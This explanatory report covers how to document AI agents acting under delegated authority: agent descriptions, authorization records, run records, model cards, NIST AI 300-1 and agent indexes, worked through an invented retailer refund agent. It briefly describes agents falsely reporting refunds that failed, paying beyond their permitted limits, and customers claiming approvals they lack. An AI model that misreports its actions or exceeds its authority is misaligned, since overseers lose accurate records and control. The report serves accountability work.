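# Documentation standards for AI agents acting under delegated authority

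## What an AI agent's documentation is for

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software or place orders, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. Its delegated authority is the permission to act that the principal has given it, along with the limits on that permission.

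Agents spend other people's money and alter other people's records, so sooner or later somebody disputes a result. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes ordinary cases in which an agent exceeds the budget for a trip, buys something its owner had ruled out, or gives away confidential information during a legitimate errand. Working out who should bear the loss requires knowing which parties took part, what authority each had and what each did. Longer chains of agents make this harder. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without records that link the request to each hand-over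 and to the purchase, the traveller cannot tell whose agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

In a simpler, invented example, an online retailer runs a customer-service agent that may issue refunds of up to $50 on its own and up to $500 with the approval of a named supervisor. It may not issue larger refunds. The agent can read orders, call a payment tool, email customers and pass fraud checks to a second agent.

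### How an agent acts

The language model inside the refund agent produces text and never touches the payment system. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request for an outside function such as a database lookup or a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model emits a request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the result is added to the conversation.

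Suppose a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived broken. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model will read: the retailer's instructions, a list of available tools with the arguments each accepts, and the customer's message. The model reads this and emits a call to the order-lookup tool. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and sends it all back to the model. The model now has the price and delivery date in its input, and it emits a call to the payment tool for $38. The harness runs that call, the payment service returns a confirmation, and the model requests an email to the customer. The loop repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of another call.

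Real runs can be much longer. Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that one turn of a conversation may include hundreds of tool calls. On each pass, the Codex harness sends the model the conversation so far, so the input keeps growing. Past a certain size, the harness replaces that input with a shorter list of items that represents the earlier conversation. The model's input at the two-hundredth call may therefore differ a good deal from the full history of the run.

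Some tool calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the conversation, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, even though every turn ends with a message to the user. That message is only the model's account of the work, and nothing in the agent loop itself stops the model from writing "I've refunded your $38" after a payment call that failed. A saved copy of the chat can therefore fail to show whether the refund went through.

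### Principal, developer, deployer

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer puts it into use in a particular setting. In the refund case, the retailer is both the deployer and the principal, because the agent pays out the retailer's money on the retailer's behalf.

The customer is neither, even though chat software labels whoever is typing as the "user". Kühlewind and Birkholz reserve "User" for the human or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. The traveller with the unwanted ticket is a user in both senses, but the owner of the broken kettle is one only in the software's sense, so their message "please refund me $400" adds nothing to what the agent may do.

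Neither the developer nor the deployer of an AI agent can write all of its documentation alone, because each knows things the other does not. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents, 13 of them business platforms on which customers configure their own agents. It describes an agent from such a platform as a joint product, because the platform company cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the work the same way. Developers are to build the systems that issue an agent's credentials and let it carry proof of who authorized it. Deployers are to adapt the identity rules to their own operations and re-attest the credentials when the agent or its model changes.

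### Autonomy and authority

An agent's autonomy and authority get confused, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organizations that adopt agents, defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. Authority is the set of permissions it holds to read, write, execute, communicate or transact.

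How much a system is permitted to do is separate from how much it decides for itself. A payroll script may pay ten thousand people a month without making any decisions, while a research agent with read-only access may plan its own work for hours without permission to change a single file. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the word "mandate" for the record of what an agent may do for its principal, which the principal creates and can revoke. The paper counts a thermostat's setpoint as a minimal mandate. The householder has given the device a task and can cancel it at will, but this does not make the thermostat an agent.

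Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy on a five-level scale based on the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, or observer. HubSpot's Breeze agents reach the top level when a company deploys them with automatic triggers, because the human then only observes. Their actions stay mostly within the company's own databases and tools, which limits the damage they can do outside. Readers need to know both the autonomy level and the permissions, since they would overestimate the danger from the level alone and would not learn from the permissions that nobody is watching each step.

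The refund agent's level depends on the size of the refund. For a $38 refund the retailer's staff are observers, and for a $180 refund the supervisor is an approver. The approval rule falls under both properties, since it brings a human into the run and puts a condition on a permission. It is more useful to record the rule with the permissions, because someone had to grant it and someone can withdraw it. Other changes affect only one property. If the retailer raises the solo limit from $50 to $100, the agent gains authority but still picks its steps the same way.

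An agent may be able to do things it has no permission to do. If the payment tool accepts any amount, for example, the agent can refund $5,000 even though it has no permission to. The foreword to the World Economic Forum playbook identifies this gap as the main obstacle to wide adoption, because organizations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what it should be authorized to do in a given context. Access is also a poor guide to permission. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people commonly give agents their own login credentials, which lets the agents impersonate them. For record-keeping, *Artificial Id* (2026) concludes that possession of a user's credential is not sufficient evidence that the user authorized a particular action.

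Authority also extends to words. The World Economic Forum includes in it the power to represent an organization and, where someone has explicitly granted it, the power to make binding commitments. If the refund agent emails a customer a promise of $700, no payment limit has stopped anything, and the retailer may have an argument on its hands about whether the promise binds it. Lawyers know the problem from human agents, whose actual authority (what the principal really granted) can differ from their apparent authority (what an outsider could reasonably believe). *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law paper, observes that the answer often turns on facts the outsider cannot see, such as *How to Count AIs* (2026)

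 lists for the human agents of a company: what the operating agreement provides, what the board authorized, what someone told the agent in private. The retailer's customers are in the same position.

### Three documents and their readers

Three documents contain the information needed in these disputes. The agent description covers what the agent consists of, what it can do and what its makers tested it for. One form of it is the agent card, which extends the model cards that developers publish about models to cover agents. The authorization record states what a particular deployed agent may do, under which conditions and with whose approval. The World Economic Forum's playbook proposes a template for this record. The run record is everything kept about one execution of the agent: inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and hand-overs.

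The agent description, the authorization record and the run record change at different rates. The developer revises the agent description with each new version, and the same description can serve hundreds of retailers. Each retailer has its own authorization record and revises that record when it changes a limit or replaces a supervisor. Each complaint the agent handles, such as one about a kettle, produces a new run record.

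| Reader | A question about the refund agent | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer, before signing | Has anyone tested this agent on refunds, and on which model? | Agent description |
| Deployer, during set-up | Which tools come with it, and which ones need a limit? | Agent description, then authorization record |
| Supervisor | Does this $180 refund need my approval? | Authorization record |
| Incident investigator | Which call paid the wrong customer, and what had the model just read? | Run record |
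| Auditor | Did the named supervisor approve every refund above $50 last quarter? | Authorization record and run records together |
| Affected person | Why did the retailer refuse my refund, and did a human look at it? | Run record, usually by way of the retailer |

Buyers can currently find little public information about the safety of AI agents. For the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no public information in 135 of 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself. They worked from public material and correspondence with developers, so a large customer under contract may well see more. Investigators can also lack records of what an agent did and who authorized it. Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that most enterprises assume they could find this out, until an incident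 sends them looking. Of the 30 indexed agents, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data that has no built-in standard for tracing or logging.

The supervisor's approvals need careful reading too. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" to keep the work going. An approval in the run record shows only that someone clicked, so the investigator still has to find out what that person saw and how many other requests arrived in the same hour.

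No single document can answer the auditor's question. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that conventional logs typically hold an entry such as "payment executed" with no clear link to the user's intent, the approvals or the steps of delegation. An authorization record lists permissions but not events. *Artificial Id* proposes a record that links the user's delegation to the agent's identity and current authority, the chosen action, the tool and the resulting change, and holds that this record need not expose the model's private reasoning. Because an agent's authority can change, the run record has to identify the version of the authorization record in force at the time. If the retailer raised the agent's limit for refunds without approval from $30 to $50 on a Tuesday, an unapproved $45 refund would have been a breach on Monday but not on Wednesday.

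### Drafts and proposals, no adopted standard

These documents have no standard form yet. On 6 July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, declined a request for a session on auditing agents, according to the document history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The topic got a session at the IETF's later meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan describes. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is an individual draft without IETF endorsement that expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

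In the United States, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asked the public which standards exist or are emerging and what metadata an agent's identity requires. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). By late October, NIST was still setting out design principles in blog posts, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

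AI standards work is scattered partly because different bodies handle different parts of it. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight such bodies and finds less direct duplication between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect. But a retailer that wants to document its refund agent in December 2026 still has to choose among drafts and fit them together itself.

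## How this differs from documentation for supervised learning models

The best-known formats for documenting AI date from the late 2010s, when most models in commercial use were trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the right answer. Suppose the retailer had built a fraud classifier years before its refund agent. Staff would have marked, say, 50,000 old refund claims as honest or fraudulent. A training algorithm would then have adjusted the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, until its predictions matched the staff's marks as often as possible.

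The developers hold back 5,000 of the marked claims as a test set and run the finished model on them. If f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for claim xᵢ and yᵢ is the staff's mark, accuracy is the fraction of test claims for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ. A classifier that gets 4,700 of the 5,000 right has an accuracy of 94%. Once the model is in use, it gives each new claim a score, and an employee looks at the score and decides whether to pay.

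### Datasheets and model cards

Anyone who wants to use somebody else's classifier needs to know what it is for, what data it learned from and how often it errs on people like their own customers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a sheet covering its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where every component has a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces some of the datasheet questions, all of which concern a collection that exists before anyone uses it: who created the dataset and on whose behalf, whether it holds all possible instances or a sample, whether it identifies groups by gender or race, and whether the collectors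 got personal data from the people themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019). They wanted people to use the cards to compare models on fairness and inclusion as well as on traditional performance measures. They meant each card to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Their two worked examples were cards for a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments.

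*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine fields, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the contents of several. "Model details" gives the version, release date, type, license and a contact, which is enough to identify a classifier whose weights stay the same after release. "Intended use" works because the model has one task with a defined input and output, such as taking in a claim and returning a score. "Factors" covers the groups and conditions across which performance might vary, such as the age of the person in a photograph.

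"Metrics" defines the performance measures, "evaluation data" describes the test set, and "quantitative analyses" reports the results, broken down by the factors. These three fields are useful only if someone knows the right answer for each test case. "Training data" describes what the model learned from. "Ethical considerations" covers sensitive data, foreseen risks and the steps taken against them, and "caveats and recommendations" gives other warnings and advice. Such advice is most useful when a person reads each prediction and can ignore it.

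Model cards had known weaknesses even for classifiers. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. Others worried that cards served practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. There was also an early sign of the trouble with agents. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* reports Hind and colleagues' observation that an AI service might combine many models trained on a variety of datasets, while its customers saw a single product.

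### The refund agent, field by field

The classifier's score depends only on its weights and the claim it is scoring, so a version number is enough to specify its behavior. The refund agent's behavior also depends on the retailer's instructions, the tools it is given, its memory (notes that the harness saves from earlier conversations and feeds into later ones) and the payments that the payment service will accept. If the retailer changes "refund damaged goods" to "refund damaged or disappointing goods", the agent may start paying different people. The model card would still be accurate because the weights have not changed, but it would not help anyone explain the new payments.

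A tabular classifier takes a row of known columns, while an agent takes whatever its harness assembles, including text from strangers. For example, a customer might write that the supervisor has already approved a $450 refund. Developers cannot document every such message in a datasheet in advance. The agent can also respond with any sequence of calls that its tools accept.

An agent can still be tested, but the score describes the model in a particular harness with particular tools. In the kettle complaint, the agent could acceptably refund the $38 at once or ask for a photograph first. A tester therefore has to build a small simulation of the shop, with orders, a payment tool and a customer who replies, and then check the payment ledger as well as the agent's closing message. A retailer with a different payment tool cannot assume that the score carries over.

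Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrong score from the fraud classifier does no harm until an employee acts on it, and the employee may notice the error first. When the refund agent gets a $38 refund wrong, the money leaves the account without anyone checking, because a supervisor reviews only refunds above $50. Some supervised models also act without human review, such as spam filters that hide mail automatically.

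The cases in a supervised model's test set are separate, so a mistake on one does not affect the next. In an agent's run, the result of each call goes into the context for later calls. An agent that looks up the wrong order at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still send money to the wrong person. If each call were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a run of 20 calls would be free of errors about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and a run of 200 calls about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). But errors in real runs are not independent. One misreading can spoil everything after it, and an agent can also notice a failed call and repair it, so accuracy per call is a poor guide to how whole runs turn out.

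Average accuracy is even less useful in a dispute about authority. If an agent pays a customer the $600 they are owed, the payment counts as correct on a test of who deserves a refund, but it breaches the retailer's rules because the agent may not pay more than $500. An agent that wrongly refuses a $40 refund has made a mistake within its authority. If 99.9% of a month's 10,000 refunds stayed within the limits, an auditor can't tell from that percentage which ten exceeded them.

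The table shows what each field in the older formats could contain for the fraud classifier, and what the refund agent needs instead or in addition.

| Field | Fraud classifier | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version of one set of weights | Versions of the model, instructions, tools, harness and access settings in use together |
| Intended use | Score refund claims for fraud | Which refunds it may pay, up to what amount and with whose approval |
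| Factors | Customer's age or region | The same, plus length of run, available tools and hostile messages |
| Metrics | Accuracy, false alarms | Whether the right payment happened, and whether every step was permitted |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 marked claims | A simulated shop, with its accounts before and after each test |
| Training data | 45,000 marked claims | The model developer's training data, plus whatever the agent reads while working |
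| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group | Results for a named combination of model, harness and tools |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, unfair suspicion | The same, plus which actions nobody can undo and who can stop the agent |
| Caveats and recommendations | "Do not reject a claim on the score alone" | Limits that software enforces, since nobody may be there to take advice |
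| Datasheet: motivation | Why staff collected and marked the claims | Why the agent has access to each source of data |
| Datasheet: composition and collection | What the old claims contain and where they came from | The messages and records that reached the agent during a run |
| Datasheet: recommended uses | Training fraud models for this shop | What the agent may do with the customer data it reads |

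Much of the right-hand column belongs in an authorization record or a run record, which a developer could not write in advance.

### NIST AI 300-1

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates only for information that organizations publish about datasets and models. NIST released it in July 2026 as an initial public draft, numbered AI 300-1. NIST plans to submit the finished text to the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee for AI standards, where it will be one of many participants. Use is voluntary, and "shall" marks only what a document must include if its publisher wants to claim conformity.

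The dataset template has seven top-level fields (NIST calls them root fields). The model template has eight: identifying descriptors, intended use, usage rights and restrictions, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. It gives more space than the 2019 model card to what happens after release, such as updates, incidents and retirement. Only the identifying descriptors are mandatory, so a document that contained nothing else would conform to the base template.

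Amironesei and Dunietz kept the templates loose to suit every context and put the detail into a "default profile" in an annex. The profile changes the evaluation and training fields from optional to recommended. Its subfields can include known failure modes, incident reports and the conditions under which outsiders tested the model.

None of these fields is a natural place to record the refund agent's $500 ceiling. Amironesei and Dunietz count only the architecture and parameters as the model. They exclude even guardrail classifiers, the small models that developers often ship with a larger model to screen its output. They leave whole systems to future work because documentation practice at that level is less mature, with little literature for a standard to build on, and because NIST has found no principled basis for including some components but not others.

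When NIST first chose the topic, systems were a possible part of it. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) reports substantial interest in documenting systems but proposes leaving them out, because a standard would have to address architectural choices, interactions between models and differing goals.

It is hard to say where a description of the refund system should end, because the agent's behavior depends on the order database and on how carefully the supervisor reads requests. But NIST offered a usable boundary in the same outline, where it defined system documentation as covering the models and "all the software around them that orchestrates, constrains, and connects them". That would include the harness and the payment limit but not the supervisor's reading habits.

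Any interested party can write a profile, which adapts the templates to a particular use such as medical data. A profile can add subfields and root fields, and it can make optional fields recommended or required. It cannot relax or contradict the base templates, and a document that conforms to the profile must also conform to the base template.

Somebody could therefore publish an agent profile with root fields for tools and approvals. The profile would fit awkwardly with the definition of a model, because a payment limit is not a property of a model's parameters and hundreds of retailers may set different limits on the same model. However, Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge in a footnote that much of their guidance would still apply to a wider object after some adaptation.

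Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST has announced a "subsequent (possibly final) revision" but does not appear to have published one by early December, so the July text is still current.

### Requests for system-level fields

In its response to the 2025 outline, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected to the exclusion of systems. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, including user interfaces and third-party parts. CDT had also found several research frameworks for documenting systems.

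This seems to conflict with NIST's complaint that the literature is thin, but both can be true if the frameworks are still research proposals that few organizations have tried. CDT asked NIST only to acknowledge that system documentation is important and to make clear that future work would focus on it. The July draft leaves systems to future work, without a date or a plan.

BSA (2025), a software trade association, raised other concerns about the outline, asking NIST for a tiered approach to documentation and for protection of sensitive proprietary information. System-level fields would add to the concern about proprietary information, because tool definitions and approval rules can reveal a good deal about how a business works. This is a fair argument against publishing all of these fields, but a weaker one against keeping them on file for an auditor or a customer under contract.

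Yue Zhao of the University of Southern California made a narrower request in a comment on the July draft, proposing that tool schemas be documented and versioned together with the model. A tool schema is the machine-readable definition of a tool, with its name, its arguments and the values each argument accepts. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a chapter Zhao wrote with colleagues, describes the comment, which NIST had not posted at the time.

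If a retailer's programmers change the payment tool's amount from dollars to cents but forget to update the description that the model reads, the model will still request a payment of 38 for a customer owed $38, and the customer will receive 38 cents. A model card would not show the change, because the model itself is the same.

Zhao's comment also proposed a question for the template: what decides whether an action the model emits takes effect? For a $38 refund the answer is the payment tool, and for a $180 refund it is the approval step. Zhao points out that AI 300-1 has no defined field for approval gates or execution policies (rules a system applies before carrying out an action). A profile could add one, but each profile's author might define it differently, and buyers would lose the comparability the templates are meant to provide. Without recorded versions of these controls, an auditor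 cannot establish that the deployed agent is the one its makers documented.

### Why models still need a description of their own

Many agents run on the same model and share its faults. If a model tends to report success after a failed tool call, the retailer's refund agent will tend to do so too, as will a bank's agent and an airline's. The developer can test the model far more thoroughly than these deployers can. A single description from the developer saves each of them from discovering the fault by accident, and gives them one place to check when a new version corrects it. If the same warning were copied into hundreds of agent descriptions, some of the copies would soon be out of date.

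In the default profile of Amironesei and Dunietz's draft, a model's document should refer to the documentation of its datasets where feasible, and add only what differs. An agent's description could refer to the model's documentation in the same way, if it identifies the exact model version. The draft is weak on this point because its default profile requires a version identifier for any dataset that outsiders can access, but only recommends one for a model. The document must still contain enough to tell whether a given model is the one it describes.

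A shared description of a model also can't fully predict how the model will behave in a particular retailer's set-up, because the developer measured the fault in its own harness. The retailer's harness may catch failed payments before the model reports them, or it may make the problem worse. The retailer can best use the model's documentation as a list of things to test for in its own set-up.

### System cards

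Leading developers already publish system cards, which are broader than model cards. A system card describes a model or product and some of the safeguards around it, and is usually published on the day of release. It typically covers tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts by testers to get past the safeguards and, increasingly, tests in which the model uses tools. OpenAI's January 2025 card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser, discussed how the agent asked its user for confirmation before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The 2019 model card has no field for this, since a model such as a smile detector takes no actions that a user would need to confirm.

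System cards have no common template, so buyers cannot easily compare them. Staufer and colleagues found that few developers publish safety evaluations of an agent as distinct from its model. A system card describes the developer's product at release, so it leaves out the retailer's instructions, payment tool and approval rules.

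## Describing the agent and its parts

An agent description has to cover the agent as it actually runs, so the refund agent's developer and the retailer must each fill in the parts they know.

### Filling in the description

The description starts with the agent's name, release number and owner at the retailer. The release number must identify the whole combination of parts, because an investigator will use it to find out which version of the agent handled a complaint. The model entry needs an exact version, since models in the same family can behave quite differently. It also needs any setting that changes how long the model reasons before answering. The system prompt is the standing text that the harness places before the customer's message, and the retailer should keep every revision in full.

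The documentation needs to include each tool's schema and a note on what the tool changes. An engineer can see from the payment tool's schema whether the tool sets a maximum amount, but not whether the retailer can get a mistaken payment back, so the note needs to include that.

The memory entry should cover what the agent stores, how long it keeps it and who can influence what is stored. If the agent notes in March that a customer claims to have standing approval for refunds, the harness may feed that note to the model in June, when nobody remembers where it came from. Connected agents also need an entry, which should name the company that runs each agent and describe the data that agent receives.

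The description should state who can stop the agent and what happens to work in progress. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four others had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, which would be a disproportionate response to one faulty refund from the retailer's agent.

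Here is the refund agent's description, with invented details:

| Field | Refund agent | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Release 3.2, in use since 2 November 2026; owner: head of customer service | Retailer |
| Model | Exact version name from the model provider; medium reasoning effort | Developer |
| Harness | Version 8.1; shortens long conversations automatically | Developer |
| System prompt | Revision 14, full text on file | Retailer |
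| Tools | Order lookup (read only); payment (irreversible after settlement); email (irreversible); schema attached for each | Both |
| Memory | The agent's own notes on past complaints, kept for 90 days | Both |
| Connected agents | Fraud-check agent from an outside company; receives the order and the customer's message | Retailer |
| Autonomy | Staff observe refunds up to $50; a supervisor approves those up to $500 | Retailer |
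| Stop mechanism | The duty manager can switch off the payment tool or the whole agent; payments already sent still go through | Both |
| Evaluation | 500 simulated complaints on release 3.2; the payment ledger was right at the end of 481 | Both |
| Known failures | In the other 19: 11 wrongful refusals, 5 refunds on the wrong order, 3 emails announcing a refund that had failed | Both |
| Permissions | See authorization record, version 7 | Retailer |

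The evaluation entry needs the number of runs as well as the release number. Suppose the agent never paid out more than $500 in any of the 500 runs. If the true rate of such payments is p, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent runs is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.6%. A clean test is therefore compatible with up to about 60 forbidden payments a month at a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month, even if the simulated complaints resembled the real ones.

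The known failures are probably the most useful part for the retailer's staff. If they know that the agent occasionally announces refunds that never happened, they can compare its emails with the ledger every evening.

### When a part changes

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, whose weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

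The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the first change to 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut delays. Anthropic reversed this on 7 April. A caching change that Anthropic shipped on 26 March contained a bug. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. The instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt code quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

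Anthropic acknowledged that at first neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. On 1 April, a user could have had both the lower effort setting and the caching bug. By 12 April both were gone, and on 17 April the new instruction was in place. An agent description that listed only a model version would have been identical on all three days. With a dated version for each part, an investigator could at least have sorted the complaints by configuration and looked for a pattern.

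Release numbers help only if somebody remembers to change them. A hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, is more dependable because changing even one character gives a completely different string. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) builds an agent's identifier by joining its registry ID to a hash of its contents. If someone at the retailer edits the refund instructions but leaves the release number at 3.2, the hash will still change.

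A file's hash changes whether someone corrects a typo or adds a new refund policy, so a person still has to decide whether to run the tests again. The retailer can also hash only the files it can read. The model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the retailer has to trust the provider's version name. The same goes for a tool that another company hosts, because that company can change the tool without telling anyone.

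### Parts lists

Software companies keep a bill of materials, a list of the packages a program depends on, so they can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version for agents that also lists model weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, initial memory and tool servers. A minimal entry for a tool server would include its name, version, hash and permissions. No working tool implements the proposal, and no standards body has ratified it.

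*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) is closer to what the retailer needs because it lists a deployed agent's tools, accessible data, approvals, credentials, memory and audit evidence. It refers to existing bills of materials for software packages and model training instead of repeating them. Staff can compare two versions of the list before a release, so they would see if release 3.3 of the refund agent added a tool for issuing store credit.

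Software can produce part of such a list by scanning the agent's code, but existing tools leave a lot out. *AgentFlow* (2026), which presents a competing tool, compares three of them. Trusera's tool produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, and found no agents, prompts or memory. Drako's found 971 components, including agents and prompts, but no links between them. Cisco's found 141 components and 22 links, mostly between agents and their models.

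A list of components that omits the links between them can leave it unclear what each agent has the authority to do. For example, a retailer's list might include a refund agent, a marketing agent and a payment tool without showing which of the two agents can pay people. A scan of the code also cannot supply the known failures or the reason for a stop procedure, so a person must write those parts of the description.

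### The AI Agent Index

The name "agent card" causes confusion because researchers, compliance staff and programmers use it for different documents. In research it usually means the template of the AI Agent Index, a public database that academics compile about other people's agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 systems available in 2024, with a 33-field card for each. The fields include the underlying model, the available actions, shutdown procedures and the findings of outside testers.

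The 2025 edition by Staufer and colleagues covers fewer agents in more depth. They began with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer and handle a variety of tasks. The agent or its developer also had to meet at least one measure of prominence, such as 10,000 searches for the agent or a company valuation of $1 billion. The product had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. These rules left 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The refund agent would not have qualified because it does only one job, but a platform used to build it might have.

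Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all. Each researcher handled the same categories of field for every agent, which made the entries more consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not experiment on the agents. The developers had four weeks to correct the drafts. About a quarter replied, but only four replies were substantive.

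The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. The gaps were worst in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. The share of empty entries in these eight fields was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. Ten of the 30 agents showed users a detailed trace of their actions along with their reasoning, and six more showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool calls.

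A developer may be active in an area even if its field is empty. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could not find public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. For example, only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but Staufer and colleagues warn that the others may have frameworks that are not public. Companies have a reason to publish good results, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that a company has no good ones, but a buyer who needs to know should ask the developer.

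Comparisons between the two editions are also risky. In the earlier edition, Casper and colleagues recorded missing information as "None" or "Unknown", without the distinction made in the later one. Only nine fields stayed the same, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

Even a filled field may contain little information. The average entry is 14 words long. The entry for the model behind Claude Code is "Any Claude model", with a default that depends on the customer's subscription. This is accurate because users can choose the model, but it does not identify the model used in a particular run.

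Staufer and colleagues list four agents as having their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The discrepancy may come from what counts as an agent's own card. The safety entries for Claude Code cite the card for Opus 4.5, a model, because that card has a section on agentic misuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a particular product, with a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access and connections to outside services such as Google Drive.

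The index describes the market as of 31 December 2025, and no later edition seems to have appeared by December 2026. New system cards for individual agents also seem scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model, but it includes tests of whether the model avoids accidentally destroying data and asks users for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models. Developers are testing how models act, but they are mostly publishing the results in documentation for models rather than agents.

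### The governance card

Inside a company, an agent card is a record that staff keep about the company's own agents. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) examined what this record should contain, interviewing 10 governance practitioners and domain experts and drawing on a survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and stands to gain if companies decide they need these cards.

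The interviewees worried about losing track of their agents. Some companies let employees without technical training build agents, and now have thousands of them. Almost all the interviewees wanted to begin with a registry that lists which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said.

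Practitioners also feared inherited access. A healthcare practitioner described how an employee authorized to see patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who isn't. The agent runs with its creator's access, so the colleague can get the records through the agent. A registry entry with only the agent's name and purpose would not reveal this.

Elsayed and Jones propose a card that lists the agent's owner, developer, risk assessment, inputs and outputs, expected behavior, level of autonomy, and the tools and other agents it interacts with. The card also requires evidence that the agent has only the access it needs. They suggest that software should fill in the card from the company's agent platforms and keep adding new test results. This would keep descriptions up to date if the platforms expose the right information, but the parts-list tools suggest that this is still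 hard.

In the survey, 76.1% of the executives rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave the same rating to automated safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. These figures offer limited support for agent cards. An audit trail is part of the run record, so the case for the card itself rests on the 10 interviews. The executives could also rate most features as critical without having to choose between them. Elsayed and Jones do not report how they recruited the survey respondents or the interviewees. Their prototype is a single card for a security-monitoring agent, and they did not test the card on users.

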